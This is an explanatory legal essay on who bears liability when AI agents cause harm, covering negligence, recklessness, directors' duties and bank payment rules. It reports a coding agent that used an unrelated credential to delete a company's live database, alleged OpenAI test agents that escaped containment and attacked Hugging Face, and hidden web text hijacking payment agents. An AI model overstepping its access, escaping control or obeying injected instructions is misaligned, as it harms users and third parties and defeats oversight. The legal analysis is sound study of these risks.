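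The provider may have the same difficulty with the developer. *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes companies that build applications on other companies' models as a squeezed middle. Their customers demand promises about how the product will behave, but the developer's terms offer few. A provider that promises the shop a reliable filter may have to bear the cost when the underlying model fails.

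Without a useful contract, the owner could ask a court to make the provider contribute. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, give the example of a hospital trust that has to compensate a patient and then seeks a contribution from the AI's developer under an English statute of 1978. That statute applies only if the other company is also liable to the victim for the same damage. The owner would therefore have to prove that the provider owed a duty of care to her customers, which raises the same problem of proximity as in Alice's case.

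If the owner sues the provider for negligence over her own losses, a court can reduce her damages if her own conduct contributed to those losses, but it cannot refuse them altogether on that ground. Pinsent Masons quote the UKJT's examples of users who ignore warnings or fail to step in when errors first appear. If she lost $10,000 and the court thought her 40% responsible because she had ignored two earlier alerts, she would recover $6,000.

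Product liability would spare her from proving carelessness, but in many places it doesn't cover software. Whittaker notes that Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a robot. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, plans to review the Act. IMDA's group found Singapore's rules even narrower and advised against expanding them without further study.

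The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have to put it into national law. A claimant must still show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Companies can't exclude this liability in their terms.

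The directive nevertheless covers few of the losses that AI agents are most likely to cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use for work. A person whose AI agent wipes her family photographs could have a claim. The shop owner couldn't claim for lost sales records, and her customers couldn't claim for money stolen with their card details. In Alice's case, the cloud company couldn't claim because it isn't an individual, and the identity-theft victims couldn't because their losses are financial. Contracts and national negligence law still govern those losses. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier to prove, but later dropped it.

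## Judging whether an authorisation was reckless

If the shop's customer file leaks because the owner was careless, a court can make her pay for the loss. If she knew about the danger and ignored it, she may face more than compensation for the same loss. In many American states a jury can add punitive damages for reckless conduct, and for many crimes recklessness is the minimum level of fault a prosecutor has to prove. Proving recklessness also takes different evidence from proving carelessness.

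Reckless authorisation means granting or continuing an AI agent's authority while consciously disregarding a serious and unjustified risk of harm. The term applies the criminal law's idea of recklessness to a principal's decisions about the agent's goals, access, limits and supervision, but it is not an established legal term.

### Accident, negligence, recklessness and intent

Suppose a thief gets hold of the customer file. The leak was an accident if the owner had taken every precaution worth taking. She was negligent if she had skipped a precaution that a reasonable owner would have taken, even if it never occurred to her that the file could leak. She was reckless if she realised it could leak and took that risk without a good reason. She intended the leak if she told the AI agent to send the thief the file in return for a share of the proceeds.

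Many American states take their definitions of recklessness from the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under the provisions in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that his conduct will cause harm. Ignoring the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. Someone who should have been aware of such a risk, but wasn't, is only negligent. Oregon's definition of recklessness, given in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Definitions Intentional Knowing Reckless* (2025), is nearly identical.

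The code defines negligence more narrowly than a suit for damages does, because it requires a gross deviation from reasonable care. The code also separates knowledge from purpose. An owner acts knowingly if she connects her AI agent to a public web page when she is practically certain that it will post customers' addresses there, even if she would rather it didn't.

The leading English case, *R v G*, concerned two boys aged 11 and 12. According to e-lawresources' *R v G & R [2003] 3 WLR House of Lords*, they lit old newspapers outside a shop, threw them under a wheelie bin and left, assuming the fire would burn itself out. It spread to the shop and caused over £1 million of damage. Under an earlier case, *Caldwell*, a jury could convict someone who had given no thought to a risk that an ordinary person would have found obvious. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, overruled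 *Caldwell* and quashed the boys' convictions. A person is now reckless about a result only if he realises it might happen and, given what he knows of the situation, it is "unreasonable to take the risk".

The English test has no equivalent of the American "gross deviation" requirement. It doesn't require a particular degree of risk either, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in other jurisdictions* explains, because recklessness depends on whether it was reasonable to take the risk. Even a small risk can be enough if there was no good reason to take it.

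Both tests require awareness of the risk, so they exclude some very dangerous behaviour. A guide from the Australian Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a motorist who lights a cigarette while filling a car with petrol and causes an explosion. The danger is very well known, but that is at best evidence that the motorist was aware of it. He is unlikely to count as reckless, because he probably wasn't thinking about the danger.

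The reason for requiring awareness is that someone who knowingly puts others at risk has decided that they should bear that risk, whereas someone who didn't notice it has made no such decision. *Caldwell* rested on something like the view that a person who never bothers to think about others deserves just as much blame. But negligence law already makes that person pay for the harm, and the extra penalties for recklessness are easier to justify against someone who was aware of the danger and could have stopped.

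### What the $400 precaution proves

The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of negligence in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose while its attendant was ashore. As *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) explains the test, a defendant who leaves out a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of the injury (P) times the size of the loss (L).

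The shop owner's $400 precaution saves 0.7% of $100,000, or $700, in expected harm, so leaving it out is negligent.

That alone doesn't make her decision reckless. If she never considered that the file could leak, she wasn't reckless in either country, because both require awareness of the risk. If she did consider it and decided to save the $400, the two tests may give different answers. She meets the English test because she knew of a risk and it was unreasonable to take it. Under the American code, her lawyer could argue that whether to spend $400 for $700 of benefit is a close enough call that many sensible people would get it wrong, so her choice was hardly a gross deviation.

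Further facts could settle whether she was reckless. Suppose the provider has told her that its AI agent emailed customer files to strangers at several other shops, and in the first ten days hers tries to do the same twice. She now has reason to think there is about a 20% chance of a leak in the remaining 20 days. Switching off file export takes five minutes and would remove 70% of that risk, reducing expected harm by $14,000. She leaves export on because it is handy during the January sales. The provider's message and the two attempts show that she knew of the danger. Because the remedy takes only five minutes, ignoring it is a gross deviation, and convenience is a poor justification.

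A better reason for taking the risk could change the result. Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, quoting the reporter of the Model Penal Code, explains that even a substantial risk isn't reckless when someone takes it for a proper purpose, and gives the example of a surgeon. A hospital might let an AI agent reorder a scarce drug overnight, knowing that it sometimes gets quantities wrong, because patients would otherwise go without. The same error rate would be much harder to defend in an AI agent that sends birthday offers.

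### Questions an assessor can ask

An assessor, such as a judge, an arbitrator or an insurer's investigator, can't observe what the owner was thinking. So the definition is more useful when broken down into questions the assessor can answer from documents and logs.

- What could the AI agent reach, and how much of that did the task need? Access that served no purpose is a risk taken for nothing.
- What was the worst plausible harm, and could anyone undo it? A shop can return surplus candles, but nobody can recall a customer file.
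- What did the principal know about earlier failures? The best evidence has a date and reached her personally, such as a warning she answered or a near miss she saw in the log.
- Which cheap limits did she leave out? This is the Hand comparison, made for each limit separately.
- What did she do after a warning? Until then her state of mind is mostly guesswork. Afterwards, she either acted or chose not to.

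The last question usually deserves the most weight, because it is the one a thoughtless person and a reckless person are most likely to answer differently. In each of the following three versions of the shop case, the leak happens on day 20, costs customers $100,000 and can't be undone.

| | Careful owner | Owner who relies on an instruction | Owner who silences the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Only what the job needs, tested beforehand | The whole customer file, with export switched on | The whole customer file, with export switched on |
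| Known failures | General news about AI agents | On day 10 she stops it from attaching the file to an email | The same on days 10 and 12, and a warning from the provider that instructions don't reliably prevent it |
| Cheap limits left out | None | Narrower access; the export switch | Narrower access; the export switch |
| After the warning | No warning came | Types "Never attach that file again" and reads the log every day | Turns off the alerts because they interrupt her |
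| Grade | Accident | Negligent | Reckless |

The owner who relies on an instruction is the hardest to judge. She knew about the danger, which is half of what recklessness requires, but she thought the instruction had dealt with it, and her daily checks of the log suggest that she sincerely believed this. An honest mistake about whether a precaution works is a defence to recklessness. It doesn't protect her from a finding of negligence, because a reasonable owner would have found the export switch. If she had read the provider's warning about instructions, she would be much closer to the third owner.

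### The PocketOS deletion

Real cases are messier because the people involved disagree about what happened. PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car-rental firms, lost its live database in April 2026. Its founder, Crane, describes the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* and blames almost everyone else.

The AI agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a problem with its login details. It looked for another credential, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to tell the cloud host, Railway, to delete a storage volume, which took nine seconds. The volume held the live data and its backups. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars and the firms had no record of them.

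PocketOS was the principal. The credential was a token that the founder had created to manage web addresses, but it could also delete data. Crane says that nobody at PocketOS knew this and that they would never have stored the token if they had. If that is true, PocketOS wasn't reckless about the deletion, because it didn't know its AI agent could delete the data.

PocketOS was probably negligent. It left a powerful, long-lived credential where an AI agent could read it, and its most recent backup stored elsewhere was three months old, although Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume also deletes the backups in it. A weekly copy kept with another company would have cost very little compared with three months of lost bookings, and would have been worth keeping even if PocketOS had never used an AI agent.

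Crane tries to discredit Cursor by listing several earlier reports of its AI agents destroying data or ignoring orders to stop, including a bug that a Cursor employee publicly acknowledged in December 2025. But if the founder had read those reports before April, they would also count against PocketOS by showing that it knew it couldn't rely on instructions.

Crane quotes a claim by Cursor's maker, the provider, that its "destructive guardrails" can stop commands that would damage live systems. If managers there knew that the guardrails often failed and kept advertising them, that would be evidence of recklessness towards customers, but a bug that the company found, admitted and fixed would not be. The only detailed account so far comes from an angry customer, so it is too early to judge the company.

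Before the incident, Railway, the cloud host, gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume from its dashboard, but it deleted the volume immediately if a program sent the same request, according to the company's own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Railway had evidently realised that people delete things by mistake. It extended the delay to programs within days of the incident, so the precaution can't have been very difficult to add. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of negligence, partly because companies might otherwise stop making repairs, but they may consider it if the defendant disputes that the repair was feasible.

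The two sides also disagree about the token. Crane complains that nobody could limit a Railway token to particular operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to a single project or environment existed, but concedes that the sign-up process made the broadest kind the easiest to create. Both may be partly right. Railway lists no token limited to one kind of operation, apart from a scheme for outside apps, so a token restricted to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live database.

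The AI agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken, is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model wrote it on request after the event. It is better evidence of what instructions the agent had. But the main rule it quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command.

Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* that Railway's blog post appeared to admit some culpability. The recovery greatly reduces any damages, but it shouldn't change the grades, since nobody at PocketOS could have been counting on it.

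### California's case against OpenAI

A developer can also be a principal if it sets its own AI agents to work on its own tests. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over tests of this kind. That July, AI agents running on experimental models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The allegations in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* are unproven, but an assessor could use them to answer nearly every question on the list.

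| Question | What California alleges |
|---|---|
| Access | The testing environment was flawed, and AI agents could get from it to the public internet |
| Worst plausible harm | Attacks on any computer connected to the internet |
| Known failures | OpenAI knew that its models behaved unpredictably and could act destructively and deceptively to finish a task |
| Limits left out | Protections that released models have, which OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed; adequate monitoring |
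| After a warning | OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it |

The phrase "ignored or missed" covers two different levels of fault. If engineers saw that AI agents had escaped and let the tests continue, OpenAI consciously disregarded a risk. If the signs sat unread in a log, the failure looks like negligence, perhaps serious negligence. California doesn't have to choose between the two, because neither of its claims, public nuisance and unfair competition, requires it to prove recklessness as such. It wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits.

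Removing the model's protections may be the easiest of OpenAI's decisions to defend, though it sounds damning. A developer has to test a model without protections to find out how dangerous it is, and that is a proper purpose, like the surgeon's. Testing without protections does make strong containment more important. If anything was unjustifiable, it was running those tests in an environment that OpenAI had reason to think a capable model could leave.

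California also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The dates of those incidents matter more than the total, because those before July would show what OpenAI knew when it authorised the tests that led to the attack. Any later incidents would help establish whether it kept testing without fixing the problem.

OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). It adds that it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The point about other labs helps OpenAI argue that it didn't depart grossly from normal practice, but in making it, OpenAI also comes close to conceding that it knew about the risk. Normal practice is only a partial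 defence, because Hand held in 1932, in a case about tugboats without working radios, that a whole industry can be careless.

### Does everyone now know the risk?

By late 2026 anyone who follows the news knows that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions. *Law at the Speed of AI* concludes that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, and so is no excuse, because a defendant has to foresee only the kind of harm. On this view, a responsible director would deploy an agent only with limited authority and a way to revoke that authority.

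Asking whether the owner could foresee the kind of harm works fairly well as a test for negligence. If she knew that AI agents send files to the wrong people, it is no defence that she had no idea this one would attach that file to that email. But the result depends on how broadly the kind of harm is described. If it is described as "financial loss", almost anything an AI agent does is foreseeable, and negligence becomes strict liability in effect. Almost nothing is foreseeable if the description is as narrow as "a customer file attached to an email about a late lamp". A sensible description would have shown the owner which precaution to take. From "it may send customer data to the wrong person", she can see that she should restrict the agent's access to customer data. "It may do something unexpected" points to no particular precaution, except perhaps not using the agent.

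Knowing in general that AI agents can cause harm proves much less about recklessness than knowing of a specific danger. Every driver knows that cars kill people, but we reserve the word "reckless" for drivers who do something like carry on after feeling the brakes fail. Likewise, a principal needs to have known something about the particular AI agent, or the kind of access it was given, that made the danger specific. The exception is a principal who gives an AI agent enormous power without limits. Someone who lets an AI agent trade with clients' pension money, with no cap and no way to stop it, can't plausibly claim to have thought about the danger only in general terms.

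What counts as foreseeable also changes over time. In early 2026, Alice could have said it was far-fetched that her booking assistant would break into a cloud company. That is harder to say since the attack on Hugging Face made headlines, although the attack involved experimental models without the usual protections and her assistant was a consumer product. An assessor should therefore ask what people knew on the day she granted the authority and on each later day that she left it in place.

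### Lay users

If recklessness requires awareness, an ordinary user who understands nothing about AI agents can hardly ever be reckless. That seems right, as it did for the two boys. A note on their case in Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution* records that a defendant's age and personal characteristics are relevant to whether he was aware of the risk. A retired teacher who connects an AI agent to her bank account because the app suggested it may not know that a web page can contain hidden instructions. She might still be negligent, judged against other non-technical users, but nobody should punish her for a danger she had never heard of.

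Requiring awareness of the risk rewards ignorance. A company could avoid learning about its AI agents' mistakes by keeping no logs and reading no bulletins, then truthfully say that it knew of no risk. For crimes that require knowledge of a fact, the Model Penal Code partly solves this by treating someone as knowing the fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it doesn't. Under that rule, a manager who suspects that an AI agent is sending out customer files, and tells staff not to look, couldn't plead ignorance. Recklessness requires awareness only of a risk, so his suspicion would probably be enough to show it even without the rule.

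The rule doesn't cover a company that never suspected a danger because it never thought about the risks. It makes sense to treat businesses and households differently here. A business that uses AI agents every day should have to read the provider's safety notices and review its own logs, and failing to do so should count as negligence whatever it knew. A household should answer for recklessness only if somebody warned it of the danger in terms it could understand and it carried on.

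A warning has to be specific and appear when the user is deciding whether to give permission. "This will let the AI agent email your customers' addresses to anyone. Two shops lost data this way last month" shows that a user who clicks "Allow" knew of the risk, while a sentence on page 14 of the terms of service does not. A click alone isn't strong evidence either, because many of Anthropic's testers approved plainly dangerous commands.

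### Judging after the harm

Everyone who judges an authorisation already knows how it turned out. Kamin and Rachlinski tested how much this knowledge affects people's judgement, using a decision structured like the shop owner's. They gave 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city with a new drawbridge. Employing an operator through the winter would cost $100,000 a year and prevent a flood that would do $1,000,000 of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Witnesses testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but had never risen as high as the new bridge.

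One group of 25 students heard the testimony as part of a planning meeting, before anything had happened, and six of them (24%) would have hired the operator. The other 51 students heard it as part of a trial, in which the city hadn't hired anyone, debris had jammed under the bridge, and a bakery had flooded. Of these, 29 (57%) held that the city should have hired the operator. The trial group also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, although both groups had heard practically the same testimony.

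Kamin and Rachlinski told about half of the students in the trial version to think of ways in which events could have turned out differently, and a judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20. The warning made no real difference, as 56% of that group found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who got no warning.

The study was small. The students decided alone instead of deliberating as a jury, and people may be more inclined to blame at a trial than in a planning meeting. But professionals seem to be affected too. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises research in which judges who knew the outcome thought the harm more foreseeable, and were more likely to find negligence, than judges who didn't. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, reports promising results from an instruction to jurors about hindsight. Courts would need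 to know why that instruction worked when the drawbridge warnings, some of which also came at the start, did not.

In the shop case, a small distortion is enough to change the finding. The $400 precaution removes 70% of the risk, so it is worth buying only if the chance of a leak is above about 0.57%. If the true chance was 0.5%, the precaution would have saved $350 on average, less than it cost, and the owner was right to skip it. An assessor who has just read about a leak and puts the chance at 1% will find her negligent.

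*Hindsight Evidence* argues that a bad outcome can still be evidence of a bad decision. Suppose half of all shop owners take the precaution and half don't, and nobody knows which kind this owner is. If leaks happen to 1% of the careless owners and 0.3% of the careful ones, a leak raises the chance that she was careless from 50% to about 77%. But if a dated record shows exactly what access she gave and which limits she set, the leak adds no evidence about those choices, and the assessor should rely on the record.

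A separate error is to assume that whoever caused an accident must have been careless. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* calls this outcome bias and distinguishes it from overestimating how predictable the accident was. A good outcome can also make conduct look more careful than it was. PocketOS's backup arrangements would look worse if Railway had never recovered the data, although the arrangements would have been the same.

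The most reliable remedy is to keep the outcome from the people who judge the decision. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that this is hardly practical with a jury, which knows there has been an accident because there is a trial. It is more practical for an insurer or an arbitration panel that deals with AI agents. The panel could grade ten authority records, nine of them from shops where nothing went wrong, without knowing which one came from the shop that had a leak. If most members think that shop's owner set reasonable limits, a leak three weeks later is a poor reason to call her reckless.

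### Directors and officers

When the principal is a company, victims or prosecutors may also want to hold the person who made the decision responsible. American courts generally hold officers liable for wrongs they personally took part in, but not merely because they held the job. An executive who overrules her security team and orders the deployment of an AI agent with full access to customer records is therefore more exposed to liability than one who never heard about the decision.

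In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General accuses both of ignoring internal and external safety warnings. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims including negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation. The case concerns ChatGPT as a chatbot, not AI agents. California's suit over the July attack names two OpenAI entities and no executive, but allows for up to 100 further defendants to be added.

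Directors also owe duties to the company. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites two American decisions on oversight, *Caremark* (1996) and *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Under these, directors of a Delaware company can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they knowingly ignore its reports. *Marchand* concerned an ice-cream maker whose products had caused fatal infections, and the court let the claim proceed because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety. A board could be in a similar position if its company's AI agents handle clients' money and it never asks for reports of their errors. Damages in these cases usually go to the company, so they may deter directors without compensating the people the AI agent harmed.

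Staff often use AI agents without telling anyone, and *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that directors ought to know about the resulting harm even if they don't. That may establish a breach of the duty of care, but it can't establish recklessness, which depends on what a director actually knew. In a large company, knowledge of the risk can also be split between people. If an engineer reads the provider's warning and a manager who never saw it renews the AI agent's access, neither has consciously disregarded the risk. A company can prevent this by requiring whoever renews the access to sign a summary of recent failures.

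Criminal liability is rarer. If a statute doesn't specify the required state of mind, the Model Penal Code requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness, so a director who was merely careless has committed no crime. There are exceptions. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, under a food-safety law that didn't require proof that he had meant any harm or known about every lapse. No general law of that kind covers AI agents. In England, recklessly impairing a computer can be an offence, but only if the defendant did something to the computer that they knew was unauthorised. Alice was asleep when her AI agent broke in, so she doesn't meet that condition.

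Recklessness is also harder to judge when a person learns of the risk only after authorising the agent. Suppose an executive authorises an AI agent in January, when nobody has reason to worry, and in March reads a report that it is damaging other companies' systems but does nothing. She authorised the agent before she knew of the risk, and since then she has only failed to act. The Model Penal Code punishes a failure to act only where the law imposes a duty to act.

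In an English case from 1983, a squatter named Miller fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for damaging the house because he had created the danger and had to do what he reasonably could about it once he noticed. The executive's position seems very similar to Miller's, if a court is willing to treat a running AI agent as a danger she created. Prosecutors would have an easier case if her authorisation had expired after 30 days, because she would then have had to renew it, with the report in front of her, to keep the agent running.

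## When an agent moves money wrongly

If an AI agent sends money to the wrong place, the quickest way to get it back is usually to dispute the payment with the bank. The bank first asks whether the customer authorised the payment, not whether she was careful. If she didn't authorise it, the bank generally has to refund most of the money within days or weeks. If she did, she has to pursue whoever received the money, or the agent's provider, and may recover nothing.

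When an AI agent makes a payment, the bank often can't tell whether the customer authorised it. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reported from a banking conference in November that a bank may know what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper allowed.

### Regulation E and its British counterpart

In the United States, Regulation E covers most electronic payments from a consumer's bank account, including debit card purchases and transfers made in a banking app. A disputed payment goes through four steps.

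1. The account must be a consumer's, held mainly for personal or household purposes. The shop's business account doesn't qualify.
2. The payment is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and she got no benefit from it.
3. There is an exception if she gave that person the means of access, such as a card or password. The person's payments then count as authorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them.
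4. If the payment was unauthorised, her share of the loss depends on how quickly she reported it.

The third step matters most for AI agents. Suppose a woman lends her brother her debit card to withdraw $50 and he withdraws $500. Under the official commentary on the regulation, which gives a family member and a co-worker as examples, she is liable for all of it. If a pickpocket steals the same card with the PIN written on it, she loses at most $50 as long as she reports it promptly. She is better protected in the second case even though she was more careless. The rule makes sense because she chose to trust her brother, and the bank had no way of knowing what they had agreed.

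An AI agent isn't a person, so it doesn't clearly fit the exception. A bank could argue that the customer gave her password to the provider, which is a company and therefore a person, or that the software is her own tool, so she started every payment herself. Under either argument, she bears the cost of the agent's ordinary mistakes.

British law approaches the question through consent.

| | US: Regulation E | UK: Payment Services Regulations 2017 |
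|---|---|---|
| Accounts protected | Consumers' accounts | Consumers' and businesses' accounts, though larger businesses can agree to give up much of the protection |
| Unauthorised payment | Someone else starts it without actual authority and the customer doesn't benefit | The customer didn't consent in the way she and the bank had agreed |
| Customer's share after a theft | $50 if she reports within two business days of learning of it; up to $500 if later; possibly more if she doesn't report within 60 days of the statement | Up to £35 |
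| Carelessness | Doesn't increase her share | Gross negligence, or deliberately breaking the security rules, can leave her with the whole loss |
| Bank's deadline | Ten business days to investigate, or usually 45 days if it credits the money meanwhile | Refund by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects her of fraud |

The European Union's rules come from the same 2015 directive as Britain's and are very similar, with a cap of €50. In all these places the bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment. Under the British rules, a record that somebody used the customer's login isn't necessarily enough proof.

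Britain and the EU also license companies to start payments from other people's accounts. If one of these payments was unauthorised, the customer's bank refunds her first and can then recover the money from the company if it was at fault. That would be a good model for AI agents, but it doesn't help someone who gives an unlicensed provider her password, because her bank could argue that she deliberately broke its security rules.

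### Three wrong payments

Suppose the shop owner also gives an AI agent the login to her personal account, which holds $6,000.

Suppose a shopper asks her AI agent for a $60 kettle and it buys a $60 toaster. In the US, her bank is unlikely to refund her, because she let the agent buy things and the seller delivered what it ordered. She would have to rely on the seller's returns policy. In Britain and the EU, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, so she could probably return the toaster without arguing about who authorised the purchase.

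Next, she tells it to spend up to $100 on sending a parcel overnight, and it spends $150. The figures are hypothetical and come from Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law*, a 2025 AAAI/ACM conference paper on AI ethics. The paper compares American agency law with the methods computer scientists use to keep models in line with their users' wishes. A human agent who overspent could have to pay the extra $50, but an AI agent has nothing to pay with. Under Regulation E, the owner would probably have to cover the $50, like the woman who lent her brother the card.

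Riedl and Desai are more optimistic. They point out that card companies can often reverse a purchase through a chargeback if the cardholder believes the AI agent exceeded its authority, and that payment systems would decline a purchase above her credit limit. But a seller can contest a chargeback, and it has a strong case if it delivered exactly what the AI agent ordered. A $5,000 credit limit also wouldn't stop an AI agent that was told to spend $100 from spending more. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his credit card to a business associate with permission to charge $500, and the associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama court held the cardholder liable, although he said he had asked American Express to cap the account at $1,000.

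Finally, hidden text on a web page hijacks the AI agent, which sends the account's $6,000 to a thief. If the payment counts as unauthorised and the account holder reports it within two business days, she loses at most $50. If it counts as authorised, she loses all $6,000.

Her case is strongest if the thief stole the login and used it himself. She never gave him access, and under the commentary on Regulation E, a payment is unauthorised if the person making it got the login from the account holder by fraud. It shouldn't matter that he tricked her software instead of her.

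The case is harder if the thief never saw the login and the AI agent made the transfer on his orders. The bank would compare the agent to a gullible co-worker whom the account holder trusted with her password, while she would compare it to a computer infected with a virus. Nobody thinks a person authorises what a virus does on their computer. Her comparison seems better, since the thief decided on the payment and used the agent to make it. But she chose to give the agent the power to move money, which people don't do with viruses, so a court could rule for either side.

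British customers may also be able to get a refund under a scheme that, since October 2024, has required banks to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money by bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. It is unclear whether the scheme applies when the fraudster tricked the AI agent without the customer's knowledge. The worst outcome for the customer would be a bank successfully arguing that the agent's consent counted as hers but that she had not been deceived. The US has no general rule of this kind. Under its terms, Wells Fargo (2025) does not treat a payment the customer authorises as unauthorised "even if you're induced to do so through fraud or deceit".

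If the $6,000 had been in the shop's account, she would be worse off in the US. American commercial law generally lets a bank treat a transfer as the customer's own if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on. A business can avoid the loss by proving that the fraud didn't come through anyone it had trusted with its payments or systems, but that would be difficult after giving an AI agent the login. The prepaid card in the shop's authorisation record would protect the shop much better than a legal argument would.

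### The banks shut AI agents out

Few customers had much reason to ask these questions before autumn 2026. Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse that September, and in October the largest American banks began turning away such AI agents.

*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase announced on its quarterly results call that it would block outside AI agents from customers' accounts. JPMorgan warned of thousands of "rogue agents" and said it was building its own protective tools. On 14 October, Bank of America told CNBC that it was limiting access until it had worked out who would be liable for payments an AI agent authorised. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account. Citi said it didn't let outside AI agents log in or make transactions.

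The banks still let approved services read balances, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). That limit is sensible, since an AI agent that can only read an account can't move money out of it. The article also noted that the broker Charles Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week.

On 22 October the news site Axios reported that banks had found unauthorised AI agents operating in customers' accounts. The Axios reporter told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that in many cases customers had handed over their passwords. Some agents had reportedly gone beyond their instructions, but Beliūnas (2026) cautioned in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that nobody had verified the most alarming claims.

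The banks would have a financial reason to keep AI agents out even if the agents were perfectly safe. Albu describes a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, which warned that AI assistants could move idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%, while the average American checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined profits. The security concerns are still real, since hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent.

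### Terms that put the loss on the customer

In November several banks went further and changed what happens when a customer gives an AI agent access to her account anyway. Citi (2026) added a section to its online user agreement that cautions customers against using outside AI agents. If a customer uses one, Citi will treat "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". She is responsible if the agent misunderstands her, does something unintended or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". If the login she gave the agent is later "shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed", Citi will also treat anything anyone does with that login as authorised.

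Other banks took similar positions within days. 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, dates PNC's change to 18 November and reports that Citizens warned its customers by email the same week that they would be responsible for everything an AI assistant did. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced a clause on outside AI tools, applying from 24 November. According to 송, the clause makes customers responsible even for transactions they neither wanted nor intended.

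A Citi spokesperson said the bank wanted customers to understand the risks of sharing their logins and to know that they were responsible for what followed. The banks have a reasonable case for holding customers responsible for an AI agent's ordinary mistakes. The banks didn't choose the agent and can't read the instructions it received, and a customer could otherwise keep the purchases she liked and dispute the rest.

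The objection is that the terms decide disputes in advance. Customers have limited liability only for unauthorised payments, so a bank that defines every payment as authorised removes the limit. The same applies to voluntary promises, such as Wells Fargo's promise to refund unauthorised card transactions that customers report promptly. Startup Fortune, which 송 cites, said that treating the use of a stolen password as the customer's instruction is a large claim for a contract to make. Citi's new section also exempts AI tools that Citi provides, which gives customers a reason to prefer them whether or not they are better.

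A bank can't enforce all of these terms just because a customer clicked "I Agree", since the law behind Regulation E bars agreements that waive the rights it gives consumers. The terms on misunderstandings and exceeded authority may survive, because they resemble the existing rule about the brother with the debit card. The term on leaked logins looks much weaker. It would treat a thief the customer never met as someone acting with her permission, and unlike the term on exceeded authority, it has no exception for applicable law. Citi also disclaims any duty to investigate whether an AI agent's actions were authorised, but Regulation E requires a bank to investigate when a consumer reports an unauthorised payment.

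Business customers are more exposed because Regulation E doesn't protect them. Under a separate part of Citi's agreement, they accept responsibility for unauthorised access with their login "by your employees and associates or by third parties".

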